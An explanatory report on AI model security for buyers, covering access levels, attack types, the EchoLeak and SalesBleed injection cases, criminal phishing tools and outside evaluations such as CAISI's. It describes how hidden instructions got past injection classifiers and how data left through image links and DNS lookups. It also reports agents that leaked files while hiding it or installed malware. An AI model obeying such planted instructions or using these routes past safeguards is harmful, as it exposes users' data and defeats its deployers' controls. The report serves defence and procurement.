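# How buyers can test the security of AI models without the vendor's own assessments

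## What does a buyer of an AI model receive, and what does the vendor keep?

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that applies them. It takes an input, such as a question, a photograph or an email, and computes an output, such as an answer, a label or a command to another program. Training a capable model is expensive, so most organisations that use one get it from someone else. The buyer is the organisation that purchases or licenses a model, or a product containing one, and uses it. The vendor is whoever sells it, which may be the developer or a reseller.

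Attackers can make a model misbehave without breaking into any computer, by writing or altering something the model will process. Developers therefore attack their own models before release, which is called red teaming, and many publish selected results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Vendors mostly keep their security assessments (internal red-team reports, attack results and measurements of robustness) private. A buyer that wants to know how well a model resists attack can trust the published summary or run its own tests, and how thoroughly it can test depends on what it bought.

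### Three kinds of purchase

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the vendor's servers. The buyer's software sends inputs through an application programming interface (API) and receives outputs, which the buyer can see along with the public documentation. The buyer writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), chooses a few settings, and decides which documents and tools to connect. It can also add a filter, a separate component that screens inputs or outputs. The buyer tests the model by sending inputs and reading the outputs. The vendor can change the model behind the interface. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main models and found that six, including Amazon, Mistral and xAI, had published no versioning protocol. Customers of those companies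 may struggle to confirm that the model they tested is the one they are now using.

A buyer sees less of a model that comes inside a product, such as a city's permit-review tool, an assistant that sorts email or a malware scanner. The vendor provides a screen and some settings but keeps the system prompt, the filters and often the name of the underlying model to itself. The buyer can still attack the whole product through the inputs that any user has. But when an attack fails, the buyer may be unable to tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the input or the product lacked the feature that the attack needed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists 30 widely used AI agents, which are products in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Nearly all run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), and developers provide safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four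 of the 30.

A buyer that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines, inspect it, retrain it and attack it as often as it likes, and nobody can swap the model without the buyer's knowledge. The buyer also takes over work that a hosting vendor would otherwise do, such as filtering and watching for abuse. It does not automatically get documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their main models, but Wan and colleagues placed all three in the bottom half of their transparency ranking. Of the five developers in the ranking that released weights, only IBM also released code that others could use to train the model.

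### The attacks, and how testers count them

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a user might ask a bank's chat assistant for a fraudulent email and be refused, then present the same request as a scene in a novel and get the email.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is more likely to be the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a job applicant might use white text on a white CV to hide an instruction to rank the applicant first. If the model can act as well as write, the same trick becomes agent hijacking. An email assistant might open a message that contains a hidden instruction and forward the month's invoices to a stranger.

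Adversarial examples are an older problem and mainly affect classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker changes an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, an attacker can pad a malicious file with harmless data until a malware scanner labels it safe, even though the file is still harmful.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody planted in the model before the buyer received it, and it appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition lock could normally admit employees and keep strangers out, but open for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Ordinary testing will miss this unless the tester happens to try those glasses.

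In data extraction, an attacker tries to make the model or the system around it reveal information that should stay private. For example, a customer might question a support assistant until it reproduces another customer's address from the records used to train it. Attackers can also target the system prompt or documents the buyer has connected.

Which of these matter depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, through which inputs, with what knowledge and effort, and to what end. For the recruitment tool, the attacker could be an applicant who controls only the CV, knows roughly what kind of software the employer uses, has an afternoon to work on it and wants an interview. Jailbreaks by the tool's users, the recruiters, are a minor concern here, though jailbreaks by users would be among the main concerns for a public chatbot.

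Testers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester attacks each of 100 scenarios ten times and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt is 5%. If those 50 successes fall in 40 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 40%. A percentage therefore means little until the tester specifies which rate it is. The grader that decides whether each attempt succeeded may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

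### Levels of access

How thoroughly a tester can test a model depends on access to the model itself and access to information about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies both kinds of access for outside experts who examine models before release. The table adapts that classification to buyers.

| Access | What a tester can do | Which buyers have it |
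|---|---|---|
| Query-only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | Every buyer of a hosted model or a product |
| Partial (grey-box) | Also see, for example, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or retrain it on chosen data | Some buyers of hosted models, for some of these functions |
| White-box | Read the weights, run computations on them and change them | Buyers that hold the model's files |
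| Documents and training details | Read about training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests | Depends on what the vendor publishes or hands over, whatever the purchase |

Whether a buyer receives the developer's account of its testing (the bottom row) does not depend on access to the weights. White-box access allows further kinds of test, but a buyer can hold every weight and still have no account of how the developer tested the model. A hosted customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement might read a full report of that testing without ever seeing the weights.

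Even when both can only query the model, a buyer can learn less than an invited expert. Developers sometimes give outside evaluators a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or let them turn off the filters, so the evaluators can judge how much protection each layer provides. A buyer generally has to test all the layers together.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of document disclosure. Minimal disclosure is a list of safeguards and some unsupported assertions about internal tests. In one real example they give, OpenAI attested to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, but did not share the results behind that statement. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and figures for how well the filters perform. Only comprehensive disclosure includes the vendor's security assessments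 themselves, in the form of full internal reports and red-team transcripts.

### What vendors withhold, and why

Published material is usually near the shallow end of that scale. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored, four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results. Three reported how well their safeguards work, but none in a form that an outsider could reproduce. The figures cover flagship models as of May 2025, which several of these developers have since replaced, so individual companies may now disclose more or less. Promises to publish can also be narrower than they sound. Amazon has committed to publishing "information about" its safety and security evaluations when it launches a frontier model, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that this is less than publishing all the assessments.

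Vendors have a serious security argument for withholding information. A transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat it, and the developer may not have fixed the weakness. Exact filter thresholds show attackers how far they can go without being blocked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study that drew on 39 experts, describes developers who restrict access because they fear theft, tampering and exploitation by criminals or states.

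Vendors also want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that even the next-word probabilities in the table can let a skilled tester work out a model's size and parts of its design. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed smaller vendors that sell AI to American local governments. These vendors, one of which called its methods "our edge", feared that anything they wrote down for a public agency could reach a competitor through a public-records request.

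Liability also gives vendors a reason not to document weaknesses. If a company documents a weakness and sells the model anyway, a customer who later sues can use that document as evidence. Wan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why developers publish more about capabilities than about risks, though this is their inference and no developer in their study states it as a motive.

These reasons do not cover everything that vendors keep back. Working attack text is dangerous to share, but a count of attempts and successes, with a description of the method, gives an attacker much less. Vendors can also share material without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective acquirers and hired penetration testers under controlled terms. The paper accepts that many security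 details should stay confidential, and concludes that independent experts should examine them on everyone else's behalf. Most models have not yet had such an audit, at least at the depth the paper proposes.

A vendor that resells another developer's model may not have the security information a buyer wants. Many of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and could not answer questions about its training or internals because the developer had never told them. They would lack the developer's red-team results for the same reason. Since so many products are built on so few model families, this will be common. A buyer that asks such a vendor for "the security assessment" should specify whether it means tests of the underlying model or tests of the product, which the reseller could have run itself.

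### What secrecy costs the buyer

Without results in a common form, a buyer cannot tell whether a product is well defended or just described well. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed copies of a standard questionnaire that American public agencies use to vet AI products. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results. In others, vendors gave figures such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products. This is indirect evidence about security testing, because the questionnaire asks about performance and data in general and vendors know that their answers may become public. Still, vendors are probably no more forthcoming about successful attacks than about accuracy. Agencies often fall back on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, which cover an organisation's general practices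 and provide little information about how a model behaves.

Confidential disclosure solves only part of this problem. It can help a large customer with bargaining power, but that customer cannot share what it learned, and a small buyer may never be offered the same access. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a general shift towards private disclosure. The report covers the effects of models on society, but outsiders face the same difficulty. Even when results are public, readers can rarely tell whether the developer softened or left out the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues make this point about safety claims generally.

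Customer demand may lead some vendors to disclose more. The three most transparent developers in the ranking by Wan and colleagues, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for such information than consumers do. The pattern is inconsistent, however. Amazon also sells its models to businesses but scored 39 out of 100, against IBM's 95, and one company declined to take part, saying that this sort of transparency does not suit enterprise-focused firms.

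### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

Even if the vendor handed over everything, the buyer would have a thorough account of only the model. The buyer gives its users a system, which consists of the model plus a system prompt, filters, data, tools and a setting in which people use it. Hurel and colleagues draw this distinction and add that one model can underlie many systems with different risks.

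The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on how the buyer uses the model. If a model follows such an instruction in one case out of 20, a buyer who uses it to summarise news articles will get an occasional bad summary, while a buyer who has connected it to a payment system may send money to the attacker. The developer's test would give the same 5% rate for both buyers, because the developer doesn't know about the payment system.

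The rate can also change. A system prompt that tells the model to be as helpful as possible to customers may weaken refusals that held in the developer's tests. The surrounding software also affects what the same model can do. Private documents give an attacker something to extract, and a public service is exposed to people who would never reach an internal tool. Some differences favour the buyer. A model with a poor record against injection does limited harm if it has no tools and a member of staff checks every output. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from one part examined in isolation. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or the users' behaviour changes.

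The vendor's assessments would still be valuable to a buyer, mainly for deciding what to test. Sending inputs and reading outputs covers only a small part of what a model might do, and Charnock and colleagues regard query-only methods as unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A buyer with the red-team transcripts could start by trying the attacks that worked on its own system. Without them, it has to find those attacks again with less access than the developer had, and usually with less time and skill.

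## What happens when weaknesses in deployed AI systems are not fixed?

A weakness in a model causes a loss only when three conditions are met. First, an attacker gets text, an image or a file into the model's input. Second, the model fails, for example by following a hidden instruction or mislabelling the input. Third, the model's permissions let that failure do damage, because the model can read private records, send data out or act on someone's account.

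### How a weakness becomes a loss

The expected loss from an unfixed weakness is roughly the number of hostile inputs the model processes, times its failure rate on them, times the average damage per failure. The number of hostile inputs depends on who can get text to the model. Anyone can fill in a public web form at almost no cost, while an assistant that reads only documents written by the buyer's own staff is exposed mainly to insiders. The damage per failure depends on what the model has permission to do.

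Suppose an attacker emails a hidden instruction to 1,000 employees, 300 of them ask an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, and the assistant follows the instruction 1% of the time. The attacker can expect three successes. These would produce three misleading summaries if the assistant can only write summaries. If it can also search company files and send data out, they would produce three leaks, and one may be enough to expose a confidential plan. Halving the failure rate would still leave an average of 1.5 successes. These estimates are only approximate because wording that works once will probably work again, so an attack is likely to either fail almost everywhere or succeed many times.

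*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain tasks when the user clicks but never checks that the click is real. Another browser extension could therefore forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The severity depended on the assistant's permissions, and Manifold rated the flaw high in general but critical for users who had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking.

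An attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents also depended on permissions. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026), an employee who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly create an agent that followed the attacker's instructions. The attack worked only if the employee had already connected at least one business application, such as Outlook or Slack. The agent ran every hour and used every connected application with approvals switched off, so an employee who had connected several applications would have exposed far more than one who had connected only one. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

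### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that a single email from outside the company could make Copilot leak that material. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the public disclosures.

The attacker needed only an employee's email address. The employee did not have to open the attacker's email or click anything. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with other material.

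Microsoft had installed a classifier to catch hidden instructions. Aim Labs worded its email as if it were addressed to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Copilot then followed the instructions and picked out sensitive details from the material it had gathered. Another instruction kept Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists as the mailbox, OneDrive storage, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had it put the stolen data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software automatically fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. To prevent this, Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links and a browser rule that blocked unapproved websites. The researchers used a link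 format that the filter did not recognise and routed the request through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Copilot had at least three safeguards, and one email got past all of them. A buyer could have discovered this only by attacking the whole system. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the weakness critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 for how severe an attack could be. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers did not get at users' data.

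### SalesBleed

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer and sales records. Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, found a set of weaknesses in Agentforce and named them SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack.

Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website so that potential customers can get in touch, and whatever a visitor types goes directly into the sales records. An attacker could type instructions into the form. When an AI agent later processed the record during normal work, it followed the instructions and looked up other records. Zenity asked only for company names and deal sizes in its test, but an attacker could have used the same method to request anything the agent's search tool could reach, including customer accounts and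 contacts.

Zenity got the data out through the domain name system, which computers use to find websites. Looking up a web address sends the name to whoever runs that domain, so data hidden in the name can leave even if no page loads. This evaded a Salesforce control meant to stop leaks through outside links.

| | EchoLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Aim Labs | Zenity Labs |
| Attacker's way in | An email to an employee | A public enquiry form |
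| Data at risk | Emails, files and chats that Copilot retrieved for the employee | Sales records, such as company names and deal sizes |
| Report to the vendor | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Full repair | May 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Publication | 11 June 2025 | 24 September 2026 |
| Known criminal use | None, according to Microsoft | Poireault mentions none, and no assurance from Salesforce that there was none |

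Microsoft knew of the weakness in its system for about four months before fully repairing it, and Salesforce for about two. The public learned of each weakness only after the repair. Vendors normally keep quiet until then to protect customers from copycat attacks. But this also meant that customers could not decide whether to disconnect sensitive data in the meantime.

The repairs closed particular routes, but similar leaks have kept appearing. Zenity traces the image trick to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing assistant. By the time of EchoLeak, the software developer Simon Willison had seen related attacks in a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributes them to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send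 data out.

SalesBleed was at least the third disclosure of a leak in Agentforce in about a year. In September 2025 researchers disclosed ForcedLeak, which the head of Aim Labs described to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. In April 2026 Capsule Security reported leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. When a vendor announces a fix, a buyer can reasonably conclude that one attack route has closed, but should still expect the model to follow hidden instructions sometimes.

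### Demonstrations, attacks in use and confirmed losses

Researchers showed that the EchoLeak and SalesBleed attacks worked on real products, but these demonstrations provide little evidence of how often criminals try the attacks. The best evidence of that comes from hostile material that security companies have found in circulation.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a phishing email that the email security company Barracuda reported in October 2026. The email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and got past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It carried a dangerous attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets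 AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes another case, in which the attack reached a real customer's computer. The company Forever Security found a file in the customer's downloads folder with the name that coding agents look for when they load standing instructions. The file contained instructions to install malware and steal login tokens. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company does not expect a fix, because both agents follow such files by design.

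There is also evidence that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. The primary source is research that the email security company Proofpoint published in July 2026. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covered it on 30 July and reported that sellers on closed forums were refining such tools and offering them by subscription. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) followed in August. Proofpoint is more cautious than the headlines suggest, and says it has yet to see injection by email "with regularity or at large scale".

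Another security company, Bitsight, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a protocol for connecting models to tools rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much interest in injection alone has grown, and forum talk is weaker evidence than an attack.

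Criminals also hijack AI models for their own use. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it a full set of instructions for breaking into other organisations' systems, including a jailbreak to prevent refusals. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them sent just to find usable models. The owner of a real server would have paid for the computing. Attackers can run up this bill without access to the buyer's data, even if the model has no sensitive permissions.

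Confirmed losses are much harder to find. None of these reports names an organisation that lost a known sum of money or set of records because a hidden instruction took over its AI system.

### Why the record may be wrong in both directions

Victims may not notice an attack. EchoLeak would have shown an employee what looked like a broken image. Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which a calendar invitation made the agent send out local files while still giving the user the expected answer. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) notes that the agent acts within the user's logged-in session. An investigator who later checked the logs might see only an employee opening files they were allowed to open.

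A company that notices an attack may record it as something else. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text telling an AI assistant to add a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. If an employee changed the details and paid the attacker, the company would probably record the case as payment fraud and might never check the assistant's summary. Companies also have little reason to publicise such incidents when the law doesn't require it. With a hosted product, the vendor holds much of the evidence, and customers cannot easily check a statement such as Microsoft's that no attacker used EchoLeak.

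Other errors inflate the record. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on Capsule Security's findings, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), which classes them as harm that has already occurred. The entry's AI-generated summary describes weaknesses that researchers discovered and vendors patched, but identifies no victim. Anyone who counted such entries would mix demonstrations with real attacks. Most companies that report attacks also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. A buyer can conclude from the record that the attacks are feasible and that criminals are trying them, but cannot calculate the yearly chance of a loss.

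### Evading a deployed classifier

The EchoLeak email is also a well-documented case of evading a deployed classifier. Careful rewording got it past Microsoft's detector, which was in use in a commercial product. Researchers did this once, by hand, but criminals now sell software that automates the same approach against spam filters.

TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* reports on an investigation by the security company Varonis into phishing software called TheMailer. Its operator sends a fraudulent message to test accounts. If the message lands in the spam folder, a language model rewrites it and the software sends it again, repeating this until the filter accepts it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the filter works, because they can see in an ordinary email account whether each attempt succeeded.

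Sellers have advertised TheMailer since March 2026 for between $3,000 and $6,000. A screenshot that Varonis examined showed a list of 145,133 addresses, mostly at Japanese businesses and universities. The list shows the intended targets, but not how many messages arrived or how many people fell for them. The damage also depends on what happens after an attack gets past a filter or scanner. A fraudulent email still has to persuade someone, whereas a malicious file might run immediately.

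### One weakness, many buyers

TheMailer groups its targets by email provider, such as Gmail or Microsoft, and adapts its messages to each provider. Customers of one provider share much of the same filtering, so a message that gets through to an attacker's test account has a good chance of getting through to that provider's other customers.

Language models create the same kind of shared exposure. In an opinion piece for Observer, Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold 88% of business use. Attackers can develop an attack once, on an account they pay for themselves, and then use it on thousands of companies. A company too small to be worth weeks of an attacker's time may therefore still receive an attack built for everyone who uses the same product. Reddy and Gujral say that over 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024,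 and one working email template could have threatened many of them.

Products from different vendors can share a weakness. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a test in which researchers examined files that websites publish to guide AI agents. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that would report back once installed. A system at a Fortune 500 company installed one in under an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. Agents built on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research all installed the packages, so switching vendors would not necessarily have helped.

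When customers share a model that the vendor hosts, one advantage is that a single fix can reach all of them. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Buyers that downloaded a model's weights must each replace or protect their own copy.

### Who bears the loss

The buyer usually bears the loss first, because the data, money and customers are its own. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data to secure it appropriately, even if a supplier handles the processing. The organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. People who suffer damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. The supplier has security duties too and can also be liable.

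If criminals had exploited SalesBleed, the consequences would have depended on what they took. Company names and deal sizes are mostly commercial secrets, so their loss would have hurt the affected company but not necessarily triggered data protection rules. Contact details of named people are personal data, so the company whose agent leaked them would have had to establish which records were taken and, where the rules required it, notify the regulator and the people concerned.

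The contract largely determines whether the buyer can recover its costs from the vendor. Williams says that vendors increasingly exclude key AI-related harms from their liability in contracts for AI agents. She quotes no contract terms, and her firm advises companies on AI, so her piece is a practitioner's impression and doesn't establish how common or broad the exclusions are. Still, she plausibly explains them by saying that a few dominant providers can set terms without negotiating and that most procurement teams lack the expertise to challenge those terms. She adds that updates made after signing can blur the responsibilities the parties agreed on.

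A claim is harder still when the product is built on another company's model. The model's developer might blame the product's design while the product's vendor blames the model, and the buyer may have a contract with only one of them. Claims are also harder when the weakness exists by design. If a coding agent is documented to follow instruction files and it follows one that an attacker planted, the vendor can argue that the product worked properly and that the buyer should have restricted it.

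## Can published outside evaluations replace the vendor's own?

Before paying for any testing, a buyer can read published government evaluations of a model, the developer's system card and leaderboards run by security companies. This evidence can help a buyer choose between models and decide which attacks to worry about. It can't replace the vendor's own assessments, because each evaluation covers a limited set of attacks on one configuration, and outside evaluators test only some of the models on sale.

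### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Z.ai published results for coding but none for resistance to hijacking or jailbreaks. The main public evidence on that resistance is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models.

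CAISI measured hijacking with a private test called HijackEval. The model works as an agent in a simulated office, using tools to handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The evaluators hide an attacker's instruction in this material and check whether the agent carries it out, partly or fully. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the week's meetings when one calendar entry tells the agent to forward a login code to a stranger. CAISI used 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three routes (email, calendar event and document).

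In the first round, CAISI used 31 attacks that were already public. For each model and each combination, it tried the attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and measured that attack on a separate set. A real attacker would also rehearse and then use whatever worked best. The separate set matters because one of the 31 attacks may do well on the first set by luck, and reporting that score would overstate the attack's strength. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in any scenario.

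That result is only partly reassuring, because developers can also read public attacks and train a model to resist them. CAISI therefore ran a second round with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to suit a particular target. An automated system searched for attacks on each model, testing one candidate at a time, and CAISI tracked how often the best attack so far succeeded. It repeated the search five times per model. The search needed more candidates to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than against the closed US models.

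The adaptive round covered just one attacker task and one route, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. The zero from the first round does not show that the model is immune. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which participants hijacked each of the 13 target models at least once.

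CAISI also tested jailbreaks. It sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious hacking purpose, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones. The model refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten agent tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. These results matter mainly to buyers whose own users might attack the model.

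### The configuration behind the result

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, without adding filters. It used a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. It did not test the model on services hosted by Z.ai or any other company, and it warns that results there may differ, especially for security.

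The findings therefore apply most directly to a buyer that downloads the same version and runs it without filters. A customer of Z.ai's hosted service may have more protection if Z.ai screens inputs, but CAISI's results don't show whether it does.

The configuration also affects the comparison with US models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 alone, but it reached the closed US models through their developers' services, with whatever filters ordinary customers get. Some of the gap may therefore come from the filters. A buyer that put a good filter in front of GLM-5.2 might narrow the gap, but it would have to run its own test to find out by how much.

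Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain or edit the model so that it stops refusing. This makes the model easier to misuse in general, but customers who can only send inputs can't change the buyer's copy this way. The more relevant risk for the buyer is that an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and practise attacks on it with no vendor watching for abuse.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI judged an earlier group of Chinese models much more harshly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four US models. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier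 models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The hijacking figure is a ratio, which is less useful to a buyer than a rate. Twelve times as many failures would mean a 12% failure rate if the US models failed in 1% of scenarios, but 60% if they failed in 5%. Buyers should also get such numbers from the original evaluation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives different jailbreak percentages from NIST's, possibly because they cover other models or requests.

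Together, the two evaluations suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. Buyers also have reason to consider who is doing the evaluating. NIST's release quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that the report shows "American AI dominates", and the government's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI's fairly favourable hijacking results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it reports findings that don't fit the political message. But the mandate influences which models get a public evaluation. A buyer choosing between two American models will find those models mainly as points of comparison for Chinese ones.

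Some CAISI evaluations contain no security results. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, covers capability and censorship, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Buyers interested in DeepSeek V4 can find security results in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where CAISI used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison.

The V4 Pro report does show why outside measurement is useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing results, and found the model about as capable as one released eight months earlier. Developers can also choose which security tests to publish.

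### System cards and the tests that vendors pay for

Security evidence in system cards varies widely in quality. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is one of the more informative examples. Beam is the American developer's first open-weight model.

Reflection ran two hijacking tests, one of them adapted from AgentDojo, an open test set from researchers at ETH Zurich that CAISI had used in its early experiments. In each attacked episode, an email or other content contained one fixed message that posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. Beam complied in 3.1% of 949 episodes in one test and 3.6% of 560 in the other. Several rival models did better, including GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that CAISI tested. A vendor that publishes a comparison it loses gives readers some reason to trust it. Reflection also says that these figures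 don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

For that, it hired Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection reports success rates per attempt and per scenario. In four areas of testing, including indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. A buyer who read only the 3.1% figure would have thought Beam much safer against a determined attacker than it is.

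The injection test also has weaknesses. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent tasks on Beam, and a model can behave oddly when it takes over a task that another model began. Gray Swan trained its attacker against Anthropic's Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do better.

An outside tester is more independent than the developer's own staff, but the developer still pays for the test, helps set its scope and usually decides whether to publish the results. Reflection published some unflattering results, but another vendor might not. When a card includes a test, the buyer should check whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, which success rate is given, and which filters and instructions were active.

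### Leaderboards from security companies

Security companies also publish rankings. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models by how often attacks succeed while the model does office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company takes tasks from an existing benchmark and adds attacks modelled on ones its researchers have discovered. The attackers' goals include stealing data and deploying ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and in 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5.

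PromptArmor's results for GLM and Beam are far worse than those from CAISI and Reflection.

| Test | Attacks | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, HijackEval | Best of 31 public attacks | 0% | – | – |
| Reflection, first test | One fixed message | – | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Reflection, second test | One fixed message | – | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| PromptArmor, FrontierBreach | Attacks modelled on the company's own research | 39.0% | 37.1% | 72.9% |

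PromptArmor's business is AI security and vendor risk, so it benefits when companies worry about their models. It also advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates against every provider's frontier models, which suggests that it wanted attacks that work. That is a reasonable way to design a test, since criminals want the same thing, but the 39% for GLM-5.2 then reflects the strength of PromptArmor's attacks as well as the weakness of the model. This result doesn't contradict CAISI's zero, because CAISI used different attacks and tasks.

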